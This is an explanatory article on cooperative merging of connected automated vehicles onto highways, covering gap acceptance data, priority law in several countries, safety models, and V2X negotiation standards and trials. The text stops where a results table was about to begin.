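# Cooperative merging of automated vehicles onto highways

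## What a merge requires: speed, space and time

In cooperative merging, vehicles share information and adjust to one another so that no driver has to find a space alone when joining highway traffic from a ramp. The first control methods came from a US programme on automated highways in the early 1990s, according to the review *Control Concepts for Facilitating Motorway On-ramp Merging Using Intelligent Vehicles* (2014).

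The mainline is the highway's group of through lanes, whose traffic normally has priority. The on-ramp brings vehicles to the mainline from another road. Where the two meet, an acceleration lane usually runs beside the mainline for a few hundred metres, and a ramp vehicle has to gain speed and move into the mainline before the lane ends. An automated vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates itself. A connected automated vehicle (CAV) also exchanges messages with other vehicles or with roadside equipment. Coordination schemes cannot command human-driven vehicles.

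The US Federal Highway Administration's *Comparing Merging Behaviors of Drivers with Vehicles Equipped with Level 3 Automation* (2025) cites an estimate that improper lane changes and merges cause roughly 240,000 to 610,000 police-reported crashes a year. The estimate comes from a 2009 source. It covers lane changes of every kind, so the number of crashes at on-ramps must be smaller, though the estimate does not show by how much.

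### One merge, step by step

A car coming off the ramp at 20 m/s (72 km/h) to join traffic moving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) has to gain speed, find a gap, line up with it, move across, and then settle into the new lane at a comfortable distance from the car ahead.

A vehicle that accelerates steadily at a rate *a* from speed *u* to speed *v* covers a distance of (v² − u²) / 2a. At 2 m/s² our car needs 125 m and five seconds, and at a gentler 1 m/s² it needs 250 m. National Highways' *Geometric design of grade separated junctions* (2022), a British design standard, sets the minimum acceleration lane on a rural motorway at 230 m, followed by a 75 m taper in which the lane narrows to nothing. It recommends extending the lane to 370 m or more where both streams will run close to capacity for over 1,000 hours a year. On a minimum-length lane, a car accelerating at 2 m/s² reaches full speed with 105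 m left, enough for three and a half seconds of travel, while one accelerating at 1 m/s² is already in the taper when it reaches full speed.

American acceleration lanes can be even shorter. The standard US guide gives 168 m for a 40 mph ramp onto a 60 mph freeway. *Determination of Freeway Acceleration Lane Length for Smooth and Safe Truck Merging* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) argues that this length leaves room to gain speed but not to search for a gap. It adds a second stretch for the search and gets 175 m for cars and 370 m for heavy trucks at a site in Houston.

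Three measures of spacing matter for the search, and people often confuse them. The gap is the clear distance between the rear of one vehicle and the front of the next. The time gap is the gap divided by the following vehicle's speed. Headway is the time between the fronts of two successive vehicles passing the same point, so it includes the time the first vehicle's length takes to pass.

Lining up with a gap is difficult because a car at mainline speed stays beside the same gap. To reach a different one, it must drive faster or slower than the traffic. Suppose the mainline vehicles are 60 m apart, front to front, and the ramp car slows to 25 m/s, 5 m/s slower than the traffic, to fall back by one place. The move takes 12 seconds, during which the car travels 300 m, more than the length of a minimum British acceleration lane. The 175 m figure is therefore probably too low whenever the first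 gap is unsuitable. Qi and colleagues allow a car about two seconds of searching, but their formula counts gaps at the rate at which they would pass a parked vehicle, and a car moving nearly as fast as the traffic meets new gaps much more slowly.

Most drivers seem to avoid the problem by merging early. For *Driving behaviour at motorway ramps and weaving segments* (2018), van Beinum, Farah and colleagues filmed from a hovering helicopter, recording every vehicle at 14 Dutch sites in free-flowing traffic. Three of the sites were on-ramps, with acceleration lanes of 300 to 340 m. About two thirds of the merging drivers there moved across within the first quarter of the lane (about 75 to 85 m). When traffic flows freely, then, most of the lane serves as a reserve for drivers who don't find a gap straight away.

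Drivers accept a short headway when they merge and lengthen it afterwards. At the busiest of the three ramps, near Delft, the mean headway rose from 1.2 s at the merge to 1.4 s ten seconds later. At the two quieter ramps, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

### How small a gap drivers accept

Traffic engineers describe the choice of gap with gap acceptance theory. Each driver has a critical gap, the smallest one that he or she will take, and turns down anything shorter. Critical gaps differ between people. TU Delft's *Gap acceptance theory and models*, a textbook chapter, recommends a distribution with a long tail on the right, for the careful drivers, and a firm limit on the left, where mechanical facts take over from temperament. One candidate is the logit form, in which the share of drivers with a critical gap of *g* or less is

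F(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(c₁ − c₂g)).

The constants c₁ and c₂ come from observation, and half the drivers would accept a gap of c₁/c₂.

A critical gap can't be observed directly, so analysts infer that it lies between the gaps a driver rejected and the one the driver accepted. Bham (2008), in *Analyzing Microscopic Behavior*, did this with vehicle trajectories from Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, treating the gaps ahead of and behind the merging car separately. For drivers entering the main lanes in free-flowing traffic, the mean critical time gap was 0.98 s to the new leader and 1.02 s to the new follower. In congestion, the means were 1.19 s and 1.24 s, though a car travels much less distance per second at low speed.

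The spread around these averages is wide. Across all the manoeuvres in the data, the variances that Bham reports correspond to standard deviations of about 0.9 s, nearly as large as the means. In about 30 per cent of the 976 lane changes, every gap the driver had passed up in the preceding five seconds was larger than the one the driver finally took. Bham excluded these cases, so the estimates describe only drivers who behaved as the theory predicts. The excluded drivers weren't necessarily irrational, since a driver may pass up an adequate gap because the car is still too slow or because there is plenty of lane left.

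Qi and colleagues used 76 hours of video from the Houston ramp to measure the whole space between two mainline vehicles, rather than its two parts separately. They found critical gaps of 2.58 to 2.63 s for cars and 3.06 to 3.47 s for heavy trucks. Bham's two free-flow values and the time taken up by a car's own length add up to about 2.2 s, which is in reasonable agreement given the different sites and methods.

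A single threshold per driver is still a simplification. Zgonnikov (2026) cites earlier studies of natural highway driving in which the decision depended on gap size, the speed of the vehicle in the target lane, and the distance left before the merging lane ended.

### The missing 25 metres

The mainline lane carries 1,800 vehicles an hour at 30 m/s, so the average headway is 3,600 / 1,800 = 2 s, or 60 m from front to front. If every car is 5 m long, the average clear gap is 55 m. This traffic is busy but not extreme. National Highways uses 1,800 vehicles an hour per lane as its maximum when it plans motorway junctions, and notes that roads can carry more with some loss of service and safety.

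The ramp car is also 5 m long. Its driver, or its software, wants a time gap of 1 s behind the new leader, which is 30 m at this speed, and wants to leave 1.5 s, or 45 m, to the new follower. The car therefore needs

30 + 5 + 45 = 80 m.

The average gap is 25 m too short.

Cautious time gaps are not the main cause of the shortfall. With Bham's free-flow values, the required gap falls to about 65 m, still 10 m more than the average gap. The Houston figure for cars, at 30 m/s, comes to nearly 80 m.

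Lighter traffic changes the answer quickly. If the speed stays at 30 m/s, the average gap reaches 80 m once the flow drops to about 1,270 vehicles an hour. But an average is not what a particular car meets on arrival. Real traffic is uneven, so some gaps on a busy road are long enough and some on a quiet road are too short. Qi and colleagues use a common model for this, the negative exponential distribution, in which the share of headways shorter than *T* seconds is

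p = 1 − e^(−qT),

where *q* is the flow in vehicles per second. A clear gap of 80 m behind a 5 m car corresponds to a headway of 85 m, or 2.83 s, and the last column of the table applies the formula to that value.

| Mainline flow (vehicles per hour) | Average headway | Average clear gap | Compared with the 80 m needed | Share of gaps too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 2 s | 55 m | 25 m short | 76% |
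| 1,200 | 3 s | 85 m | 5 m to spare | 61% |
| 900 | 4 s | 115 m | 35 m to spare | 51% |
| 600 | 6 s | 175 m | 95 m to spare | 38% |

The percentages are rough, especially in the top row, because the exponential model permits headways shorter than a car's own length. Even at 1,800 vehicles an hour, about one gap in four would be long enough, so the difficulty is partly in being next to the right gap at the right moment. At 600 an hour, the average gap is more than twice the length needed, yet over a third of arriving cars would be beside a gap that is too short. A small change of speed on the ramp usually solves this when traffic is light. In heavy traffic, the next usable gap may be several vehicles away, and the ramp car needs 300 m of road for each place it falls back, so the gap will often be out of reach and a mainline vehicle must make room.

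### Three tasks, and what messages could add

One task is to settle whether the ramp car enters ahead of or behind a given mainline vehicle. The law requires the vehicle without priority to give way, but two drivers, or two computers, cannot tell from this rule alone which gap the ramp car is aiming for.

The ramp car also needs a gap to merge into. The new leader can speed up a little, the new follower can slow down or change lanes, or the ramp car can adjust to meet a gap that already exists. *Control Concepts for Facilitating Motorway On-ramp Merging Using Intelligent Vehicles* describes two early approaches. In 1993, Yang and colleagues only guided ramp vehicles towards existing gaps. In 1997, Antoniotti and colleagues also gave mainline vehicles a "yield" phase, in which they dropped back until the gap was large enough.

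Human drivers do less of this than one might expect when traffic flows freely. Van Beinum and colleagues studied mainline vehicles that had another vehicle merge in front of them. At the busier sites, their headways averaged about 3.4 s both ten seconds before the merge and at the merge itself. Their speed did not change significantly either. The merging drivers mostly chose gaps that were already large. Courtesy lane changes, in which a mainline driver moves over to clear the way, made up 4 to 9 per cent of all lane changes around the three on-ramps. These findings do not show what drivers do in dense traffic, where the need is greater.

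Finally, the vehicle needs a fallback in case no gap appears before the lane ends. Stopping is the obvious option, but a poor one. From a standstill, a car accelerating at 2 m/s² needs 225 m to reach 30 m/s, which is almost the entire minimum lane length, and it has to find a gap while accelerating.

*Merging Control Strategies of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles at Freeway On-Ramps* (Zhu, Easa and Gao, 2022) similarly divides control methods into tactical control, which picks the merging order and the gap, and operational control, which sets each vehicle's acceleration from moment to moment.

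An automated vehicle could attempt all of this with its own cameras, radar and laser scanners, but these sensors cannot see past obstacles. A curve, a crest, a bridge pier or a truck can hide the vehicles it needs to see. National Highways requires a clear view between ramp and mainline along the nose, the hatched wedge of paving where the two roads converge. On a rural motorway the nose is 115 m long, and a car travelling at 20 m/s passes it in just under six seconds, about half the 12 seconds it took to fall back by one place. A radio message with the position and speed of mainline vehicles could reach the car well before the nose, while it still has room to adjust. Earlier research summarised by Qi and colleagues suggests that seeing the mainline early helps human drivers too. Drivers with a good view tended to use the full lane, while those with an obstructed view were more likely to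 push in wherever they could to avoid getting trapped.

Vehicles can also use messages to share what they are about to do, which no sensor can measure. Zhu and colleagues see the main promise of CAVs in their ability to negotiate a plan in real time and then carry it out with less delay and error than a person would.

All of this depends on how many vehicles can take part. The penetration rate is the share of vehicles that are CAVs, and mixed traffic is traffic that includes both CAVs and human-driven vehicles. If CAVs are scattered at random, the chance that both vehicles bordering a given gap are CAVs is the square of the penetration rate, so it is 25 per cent when half the vehicles are CAVs and 1 per cent when a tenth are. A roadside sensor can report the position of a vehicle that has no radio, but it cannot send the driver a request to slow down. Of the 44 papers that Zhu and colleagues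 reviewed, 24 dealt with a single-lane mainline on which every vehicle is a CAV.

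## Who must give way at the end of an on-ramp

A mainline vehicle that receives a request to slow down usually has no legal duty to agree. Legislators have written different rules on priority, the legal right to go first.

### Four versions of the rule

Germany has the simplest rule. Section 18(3) of its road traffic order, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), gives unconditional priority to traffic on a motorway's through lanes. Britain's rule is similar but advisory. Under rule 259, in The Highway Code's *Motorways (253 to 274)*, joining drivers "should" give priority to traffic already on the motorway and match their speed to it. The Code uses "must" for legal duties and "should" for advice, so ignoring rule 259 is not an offence in itself, but a court can still count it against the driver, for instance in a case of careless driving.

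Where merge signs mark the junction, the Michigan Vehicle Code's *Right of way; rules; violation as civil infraction* (1949) requires the entering driver to yield to any vehicle close enough to be an "immediate hazard" and to adjust speed to merge safely. The statute gives no distance or time for "immediate hazard". It also takes the right of way from anyone who is speeding. A ramp car with radar could detect the speeding, but this would help it little, because the clause does not give the lost right of way to anyone else and a speeding vehicle needs more room to brake.

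The Illinois General Assembly's *Merging traffic* sets aside the state's ordinary right-of-way rule where there are lanes for merging, and requires each driver on the converging roadways to adjust speed and position to avoid a collision. A mainline driver who sees a car running out of lane but holds speed is therefore in a weaker legal position in Illinois than in Michigan. The drawback for anyone writing software is that the Illinois rule does not specify which vehicle goes first.

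Alternate merging, also called zipper merging, settles who goes first. Where a lane ends, section 7(4) of the German order requires drivers in the continuing lane to let the others in one at a time, just before the narrowing. The appeal court in Cologne has held that this rule does not cover acceleration lanes, even though they also end, and that a driver joining a motorway has to wait for mainline traffic. Where a road narrows to one lane and neither lane has priority, a 2022 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires mutual consideration. The ruling is covered in *Verkehrsjurist* (2022), the law journal of the motoring club ACE. This requirement is close to the Illinois position.

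In OGH (1979), Austria's Supreme Court held that drivers who take turns even though one of them has priority must follow the rules on waiving priority. Later rulings, beginning with OGH (2004), add that the driver in the ending lane must yield when two single vehicles meet or when the first vehicles of two queues meet. In Illinois, the General Assembly's *625 ILCS 5/2-112* requires the state's driving manual to recommend zipper merging where the number of lanes drops.

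### Priority, courtesy and passing order

Mainline drivers have the right of way until they choose to slow down or change lanes for a merging vehicle, which they do as a courtesy. *Die Autobahn* (2020), a booklet by the Swiss motoring club Touring Club Schweiz, encourages them to do this when traffic allows, but warns merging drivers not to count on it.

Section 11(3) of the German road traffic rules, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz text, obliges a driver with priority to give it up when the traffic situation demands it. Section 4(1) forbids a leading driver to brake hard without a compelling reason, and courtesy to a car on the ramp probably isn't one. Under section 11(3), other people may rely on a driver's waiver of priority only if they have reached an understanding with that driver, which matters a great deal for automated merging.

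A passing order is the sequence in which an algorithm lets vehicles through the merge point, where the two streams become one. A coordinator, meaning a roadside unit or server that keeps a list of approaching vehicles, might base the order on arrival times or total delay (a later section compares the methods). The order need not depend on which vehicle has priority, and problems arise when a designer treats a vehicle's place in the list as a right of way.

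Suppose the coordinator puts the ramp car ahead of a mainline vehicle, M. If M is a CAV that has received and accepted the order, it has waived its priority and the ramp car can plan on a gap. If a person is driving M, the coordinator is only predicting that the driver will make room, since the driver has received no message and agreed to nothing. In Germany, Britain or Michigan, M's driver can normally hold a steady speed without breaking any rule. If the driver does so, the ramp car reaches the merge point on schedule but has only the 55 m gap from the earlier example, when it needs 80 m.

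People often yield without exchanging messages, and once M has left a large enough gap, the ramp car can use it. The reason for the gap hardly matters by then. But the ramp car can't plan its merge around that gap ten seconds before it exists just because it sees M slowing down. M's driver may be slowing for a curve or a truck ahead, and can change their mind. A later section covers how to predict whether a driver will yield.

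The coordinator should leave every human-driven mainline vehicle in the place that priority gives it, and move only vehicles that have agreed. Only the vehicle behind the gap has to give way, since the one in front can carry on. So when a tenth of vehicles are CAVs, the coordinator can open about 10 per cent of gaps by agreement. If it needed a CAV at both ends of the gap, it could open only 1 per cent.

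It seems to be an open question whether an exchange between two computers counts as an "understanding" under section 11(3), which was written with two people in mind.

### Near the end of the lane with no gap

In dense traffic, the mainline might slow to 10 m/s (36 km/h), with vehicles every 20 m from front to front and clear gaps of 15 m. To keep the same time gaps as before, 1 s ahead and 1.5 s behind, the same ramp car needs a clear gap of 10 + 5 + 15 = 30 m. If it is doing 10 m/s with 40 m of lane left and nobody makes room, it must start braking within 1.5 s, because stopping at 2 m/s² takes 25 m.

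**Stopping.** *Bußgeldfallen auf der Autobahn*, a guide by the German law firm Anwaltskanzlei Lenné, tells drivers who find no gap that they must stop at the end of the lane. Germany's traffic order bans stopping on acceleration lanes (section 12(1)) and anywhere on motorways (section 18(8)), but the conflict is mostly one of wording, because the country's administrative guidance defines stopping as a deliberate interruption that traffic has not caused. A driver held up at the lane end is therefore waiting, in the legal sense. Rule 271 of Britain's Highway Code bans stopping on slip roads and carriageways except in an emergency or on instruction, but the regulations behind it excuse a vehicle on the carriageway that other vehicles prevent from moving on.

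The legal exposure is therefore small, and the physical risk depends on how fast the mainline is moving. A stopped car needs five seconds and 25 m to get back to 10 m/s. A follower at a steady 10 m/s covers 50 m in that time, so the car needs 25 m of extra space behind it. If the mainline is moving at 30 m/s, it needs 225 m. A stopped car is also a hazard to the next vehicle on the ramp, whose driver may be looking over their shoulder for a gap.

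**Creeping.** The car could instead brake to 3 m/s and roll forward with its indicator on. It then has about five seconds before it must stop, during which two more mainline gaps pass it. It needs about 12 m of extra space behind it, down from 25 m. Section 3(2) of the German order forbids drivers from obstructing traffic by going too slowly without good reason, but having no gap to merge into is a good reason. Creeping looks like the best of the four options in slow traffic, but in fast traffic it has much the same problem as stopping.

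A 5 m car that forces its way into a 15 m gap leaves 5 m at each end, or half a second. This works if the driver behind brakes. Auto-Medienportal's *Urteil* describes a driver on the German A45 who tried to join stop-and-go traffic, could not complete the lane change, and stopped diagonally across the acceleration lane and the right-hand lane. The driver of an articulated lorry behind did not see the car and hit it. The car's driver faced a penalty for negligently ignoring the mainline's priority, an offence for which Anwaltskanzlei Lenné lists a fine of €75 and one penalty point.

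The appeal court in Hamm used the case to define when that priority ends. *Informationen aus dem Bereich Verkehr* (2018), a Münster police newsletter, reports that priority continues in stop-and-go traffic and ends only once the mainline has come to a standstill, after which everyone owes general consideration. Auto-Medienportal puts the threshold at "almost" a standstill. The difference would matter for an automated vehicle that has to act at walking pace, and its designers would do well to assume that the mainline still has priority.

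Touring Club Schweiz advises drivers not to stop at the lane end but to continue a short way along the hard shoulder if necessary, when it is clear. This makes physical sense because the car keeps its speed and gains 10 m of road per second. But this is a motoring club's advice, not a statement of Swiss law. The Highway Code bans use of the shoulder except in an emergency or on instruction, and the German order does not count it as part of the carriageway, which vehicles must use. A broken-down car may also be on the shoulder. An automated vehicle could reasonably use the shoulder to avoid an imminent collision, but not as a routine extension of the acceleration lane.

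All four options get worse the later the car chooses, which is a reason to plan abort manoeuvres well before the lane ends.

### "Right of way is given, not taken"

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a formal model of safe driving that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and automated driving systems, published in 2017. One of its five basic rules is that right of way is given, not taken. A vehicle with priority may not drive into someone who fails to yield. Under this rule, a car on the ramp can't gain priority by edging into the lane.

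RSS judges whether a vehicle may enter by the distances that result. A rear vehicle at speed *v*ᵣ is at a safe distance behind a front vehicle at speed *v*f if the distance is at least

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − vf² / 2B.

Here ρ is the rear vehicle's response time, *a* the most it might accelerate during that time, *b* the least it will brake afterwards, and *B* the hardest the front vehicle might brake. The model leaves these values open, so this example uses *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s², with a response time of 1 s for a human and 0.5 s for the automated car. If all the vehicles are travelling at 10 m/s, the ramp car needs about 23 m behind it and 14 m in front. Including its own length, it needs a gap of 42 m, but the gap is only 15 m. RSS therefore requires the car to stay out and, if nothing changes, to stop.

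The formula allows for a follower who speeds up for a full second after the ramp car appears, so the ramp car can enter without that driver's agreement. Entering still requires the driver to then brake moderately to avoid a crash, which is fair to expect of anyone on the road. Consent matters earlier, when a 42 m gap has to open.

That is also the model's weakness in this case. RSS can keep the ramp car from causing a collision, but it can't guarantee that the car will ever merge, and with cautious values the car might wait a very long time. Low speed helps a lot, because at 2 m/s the required gap shrinks to 12 m, which one patient driver can open in a few seconds.

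### What the rules ask of automated vehicles

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required vehicles with an autonomous driving function to obey traffic rules without human help. If such a vehicle could continue only by breaking the rules, it must put itself into a minimal-risk condition, and a human technical supervisor can then approve a manoeuvre that lets it continue. The vehicle therefore may not force its way into traffic, and it is doubtful whether it may use the shoulder. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to drive legally and safely, and the benchmark for safety is careful and competent human drivers. Since rule 259 is advice, British regulators will have to decide how strictly software must follow a rule worded with "should".

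United Nations Regulation No. 79 covers automatic lane changes that a driver supervises. It treats a lane change as critical if the vehicle approaching from behind would have to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 s after the manoeuvre begins, to stay at least one second's travel away. A car at 20 m/s moving in front of one at 30 m/s would therefore need a gap of about 41 m, made up of 4 m lost before braking starts, 16.7 m lost during braking, and the 20 m that must remain. This threshold is one possible reading of Michigan's "immediate hazard", but Michigan courts don't have to adopt it.

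Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, covers the same situation for the vehicle on the mainline. The automated vehicle must avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in if the sideways movement was visible for 0.72 s and the time to collision is more than the speed difference divided by 12 m/s², plus 0.35 s. At the same two speeds, this limit is 1.18 s, or a gap of about 12 m. An automated mainline vehicle must therefore handle cut-ins 29 m closer than an automatic lane change may make at these speeds, which provides a margin for other people's mistakes.

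### Who pays when an agreement fails

Suppose M accepts a request to yield, the ramp car moves over, and M fails to slow down. German courts tend to presume that the merging driver caused a crash at the merge. M's recorded acceptance would be strong evidence against that presumption if the court treats it as an understanding under section 11(3). Each vehicle's keeper is liable even without fault, and the court divides the loss according to how far each vehicle caused it. If M's driver never agreed to anything, most of the loss would probably fall on the ramp car's side, whatever the passing order was.

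In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay first when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as a manufacturer. In Illinois, a claimant who is more than half to blame recovers nothing. Both drivers there have a duty to adjust, so M's failure to slow should count more against M than it would in Michigan.

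The coordinator's legal responsibility is the hardest to determine. The German, British, Michigan and Illinois merging rules address drivers or vehicles, and none mentions a roadside server that tells two vehicles in which order to pass. If a vehicle follows a bad instruction, liability for its driving stays on the vehicle's side, though its insurer could try to recover the loss from the coordinator's operator or software supplier. This should get easier in the European Union because the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product.

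## Exchanging messages and agreeing on a manoeuvre

Under German law, a driver merging from a ramp can rely on a mainline driver to give up priority only if the two have reached an understanding. Two automated vehicles would have to reach that understanding by radio.

The simplest message is a status report, called a basic safety message in the US and a cooperative awareness message in Europe. It gives the sender's position, speed and heading. A connected vehicle broadcasts it up to ten times a second to all receivers within a few hundred metres. At ten reports a second, a vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 3 m between reports.

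Manoeuvre messages describe what a vehicle is about to do. *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024), from Europe's telecommunications standards body, ETSI, describes a format that includes one or more trajectories reaching about 30 seconds ahead, or 900 m of road at 30 m/s. Vehicles send these messages periodically, and the right rate is a compromise because frequent messages keep information about other vehicles' plans up to date but may saturate the radio channel, as Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues point out.

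### Four classes of cooperation

The engineering body SAE International sorts cooperation into four classes in J3216, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation*, which it revised in April 2025.

In status-sharing (Class A), vehicles report where they are and what their sensors detect. The mainline vehicle M broadcasts its position and speed, so the ramp car receives them before its own sensors can detect M. Human-driven cars with a radio can also take part because the sender doesn't have to change how it drives, according to FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary.

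With intent-sharing (Class B), a vehicle also sends its plan. M might announce that it will hold 30 m/s for the next ten seconds, and the ramp car could then aim for the space behind it. In *Evaluating Intent Sharing Communication using Real Connected Vehicles*, Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2023) tested such messages on real vehicles with commercially available radios.

Agreement-seeking cooperation (Class C) starts when the ramp car proposes a plan that covers M's actions as well as its own, for instance that M slow to 28 m/s and let the ramp car in ahead. M can accept, refuse or suggest something else. M may depart from the plan even after accepting it, and FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) requires every participant to drive competently whatever the others do.

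In prescriptive cooperation (Class D), a roadside unit commands M to slow down and M complies. M's agreement isn't needed at that moment, because Class D relies on a prior understanding that vehicles will follow such commands. Cars under human control cannot take part, as FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) explains.

SAE International and ETSI classify roadside-directed merging differently. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes it as prescriptive and gives a procedure for testing it in simulation and on a track. ETSI also has a prescriptive class, mostly for police, emergency and road-operator tasks, but its highway merge example is agreement-seeking, so M can refuse. ETSI's approach fits more easily with the merging laws covered earlier, which don't mention roadside servers.

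### From request to merge

In ETSI's scheme for vehicles that negotiate directly, every vehicle broadcasts a reference trajectory, the path and speed that it currently plans to drive. Reference trajectories must not conflict. If two of them do, the vehicle without priority has to change its own, so the ramp car's reference trajectory might show it slowing down or stopping before the lane ends. A merge ahead of M then goes through these steps:

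1. The ramp car broadcasts a second, requested trajectory, in which it merges ahead of M. It can't drive this one yet because M is in the way. Alternatively, M starts the exchange by offering a trajectory that would make room.
2. M checks whether the request conflicts with its own reference trajectory. If it does, M looks for a way to make room and works out what that would cost it.
3. If the cost is low enough, M adopts the new trajectory as its reference and sends an acceptance. Otherwise it keeps its old trajectory and sends a refusal that quotes the request's identification number.
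4. After an acceptance, the ramp car makes the requested trajectory its new reference, and both vehicles are now broadcasting plans that fit together.
5. M drops back. The ramp car moves over once its own sensors confirm that the gap exists.
6. If M changes its plan, or an unconnected car takes the gap, the vehicles can negotiate again. Failing that, the ordinary traffic rules apply, and the usual fallback is to slow down.

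In the earlier example, the gap was 25 m too short. If M drives 2 m/s slower than the traffic ahead, it needs 12.5 seconds to open that much space, and a ramp car at 20 m/s travels 250 m in that time. The request therefore must be sent while the ramp car is still far from the merge point, probably before it can see M.

M's cost for a trajectory is a number between −1 and 1. A cost of −1 represents the best trajectory a vehicle could have if everyone made way for it, and 1 represents the greatest effort it would make to help another vehicle. For a ramp car running out of lane, the requested trajectory has a much lower cost than the reference one, and that difference signals urgency. In a similar example from ETSI, an obstacle closes a lane and two vehicles want the same gap. The target vehicle accepts the one in the closing lane. But each manufacturer uses its own cost formula, so two cars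 can assign different costs to the same trajectory. A manufacturer could presumably also make its cars' requests look more urgent than they are.

In the basic version of the scheme, M sends no explicit answer, so the ramp car has to infer consent from M's new reference trajectory. This partly brings back the problem of mistaking a driver who slows for a truck ahead for one who is yielding. An explicit acceptance removes the doubt and would be better evidence in court.

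Some conflicts persist because the vehicles use different safety thresholds. A ramp car may accept a time to collision of less than one second, while M requires a longer one. The ramp car then detects no conflict to resolve, and M must either slow down or accept the shorter time.

SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), known as J3186, defines a comparable exchange between vehicles. It divides a manoeuvre into parts and specifies, for each part, which vehicle will carry it out, which vehicles it affects, when it will happen, and which piece of road it involves. According to ETSI's comparison, the piece of road can be a trajectory, a box at a given position, or a box defined by one or two surrounding vehicles. The last option suits merging well because a gap between two cars moves with them.

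J3186 is a published standard, but only in its first edition, and its new message types still had to be added to J2735, the American message dictionary. ETSI's document is a preparatory study for a later technical specification, and ETSI intends to work with SAE to reduce the differences between their work. Even with a shared message format, two cars that both understand a request may carry out the same manoeuvre differently, and ETSI leaves open how to prevent this.

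### Asking from the roadside

A roadside unit can make the request on the ramp car's behalf. In ETSI's highway merge example, the unit detects a car on the ramp and asks M to let it in. If M accepts and slows a little, the ramp car sees the gap open and merges. Only M has to be a CAV; the ramp car can have a human driver and no radio, since a camera can detect its indicator.

*AutoMCM* (2021) describes a protocol that predates the current standards. A roadside unit identifies mainline vehicles that might collide with a merging vehicle and sends them instructions to adjust their speed.

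ETSI considers one-way messages the safest arrangement because every vehicle stays responsible for its own driving and none relies on another's commitment. The arrangement is less efficient, however, because a ramp driver who doesn't know that M has agreed can't start matching speeds until the gap is visible.

### The CARMA track test

CARMA is a software platform for cooperative driving from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). FHWA's *Integrated Highway Prototype Using Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA)* (2025) describes how the agency used CARMA to combine merging with platooning, in which a string of vehicles drives close together under joint speed control.

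Two vehicles started on the mainline at 35 mph (16 m/s), identified each other and formed a platoon, with the front vehicle as leader. The leader requested the rules for this stretch of road from a cloud server and received a speed and a set of platooning rules. The platoon slowed to 30 mph. A third vehicle, on the ramp, requested its own speed rules from the server and accelerated to its target speed.

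When the platoon entered the merge area, the ramp vehicle sent the leader a request to join. The leader accepted, the two agreed on a trajectory, and the ramp vehicle followed it onto the mainline. The three vehicles then kept exchanging messages as one platoon until they left the controlled stretch and returned to 35 mph.

FHWA ran the full tests on a 2.25-mile oval track in Auburndale, Florida. The core scenario used three vehicles, and the whole programme used up to five. All were Level 2+ vehicles, which steered and controlled their speed under a driver's constant supervision. The traffic data behind the speed advice came from simulation, as did the throughput gains FHWA reports. The government's Volpe Center confirmed that vehicles could join a platoon at the front or rear and follow the speed advice.

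Entry between two platoon members was left for later work. That is a large omission, because a vehicle joining at either end can use existing space, whereas the difficult merges need another vehicle to open a gap. The prototype also couldn't detect and avoid objects, and FHWA wants vehicles to keep their lane more reliably at highway speeds before it moves to public roads.

Another limitation is that platoon negotiations could not begin until the ramp vehicle was at least alongside the mainline. In the earlier example, a car needed 300 m to fall back by one place, so a negotiation that starts this late loses much of the distance that early messages are meant to gain.

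### Trials beyond the track

Japan has tried roadside merging support on a public motorway, the Shin-Tomei Expressway. Sensors detect approaching mainline traffic, and a roadside transmitter sends the information to automated trucks that are about to merge. This amounts to status-sharing, so a truck can choose a gap earlier but can't request that other vehicles open one.

ETSI describes three European projects that have experimented with messages for agreeing on a manoeuvre. In France's PAC V2X, roadside units broadcast a list of timed waypoints for each vehicle, and a vehicle signalled acceptance by following them. Germany's IMAGinE developed a way for vehicles to exchange trajectories and costs. The EU's TransAID combined the two approaches, and *Infrastructure Support for Cooperative Maneuvers*, a paper from that project, proposed a single message that works with or without roadside equipment.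 ETSI's account covers the message formats but gives no success rates for merging, so it doesn't show how well any of them would work on a busy ramp.

### Which car sent the message

Suppose mainline car M accepts a ramp car's merge request just as the ramp car's radar detects three mainline vehicles. M's message includes its position, but satellite positioning is typically off by 1 to 5 m, so the ramp car could match the message to the wrong vehicle. It would then move in front of a car that hasn't agreed to let it in, even though its agreement with M is valid. The first sign of the error would be that the car behind the intended gap doesn't slow down.

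In a single lane with 60 m between vehicles, an error of 5 m would rarely cause confusion. The same error matters more in a queue, or where a second lane runs 3.5 m away and most of the cars in it send no messages.

Liu, Jahedinia and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Connected Vehicle Identification-Aware Mixed Traffic Freeway Cooperative Merging*, use a statistical test for the match. If the reported and radar-measured positions differ by *x* lengthways and *y* sideways, the message may belong to the vehicle when

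(x² + y²) / σ² < k.

Here σ is the typical size of the difference and *k* is a threshold from the chi-square distribution. If the test is allowed to wrongly reject one true match in twenty, *k* is 5.99. The paper uses a σ of 1 m, so the two positions must lie within 2.4 m of each other. That σ is at the favourable end of the range, and at 3 m the limit would be about 7 m, or two lane widths. The ramp car repeats the test over several readings. The paper sets the time for identification at 3.5 seconds, counted only from when the ramp car has a clear view of the mainline.

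To measure the effect of the delay, Liu and colleagues built 200 risky merges from drone recordings of German motorways, 100 in the first third of the acceleration lane and 100 in the second, and simulated each under different conditions. The results below are for the first third. The last two columns give the root mean square of acceleration, which is higher when a ride is less comfortable.

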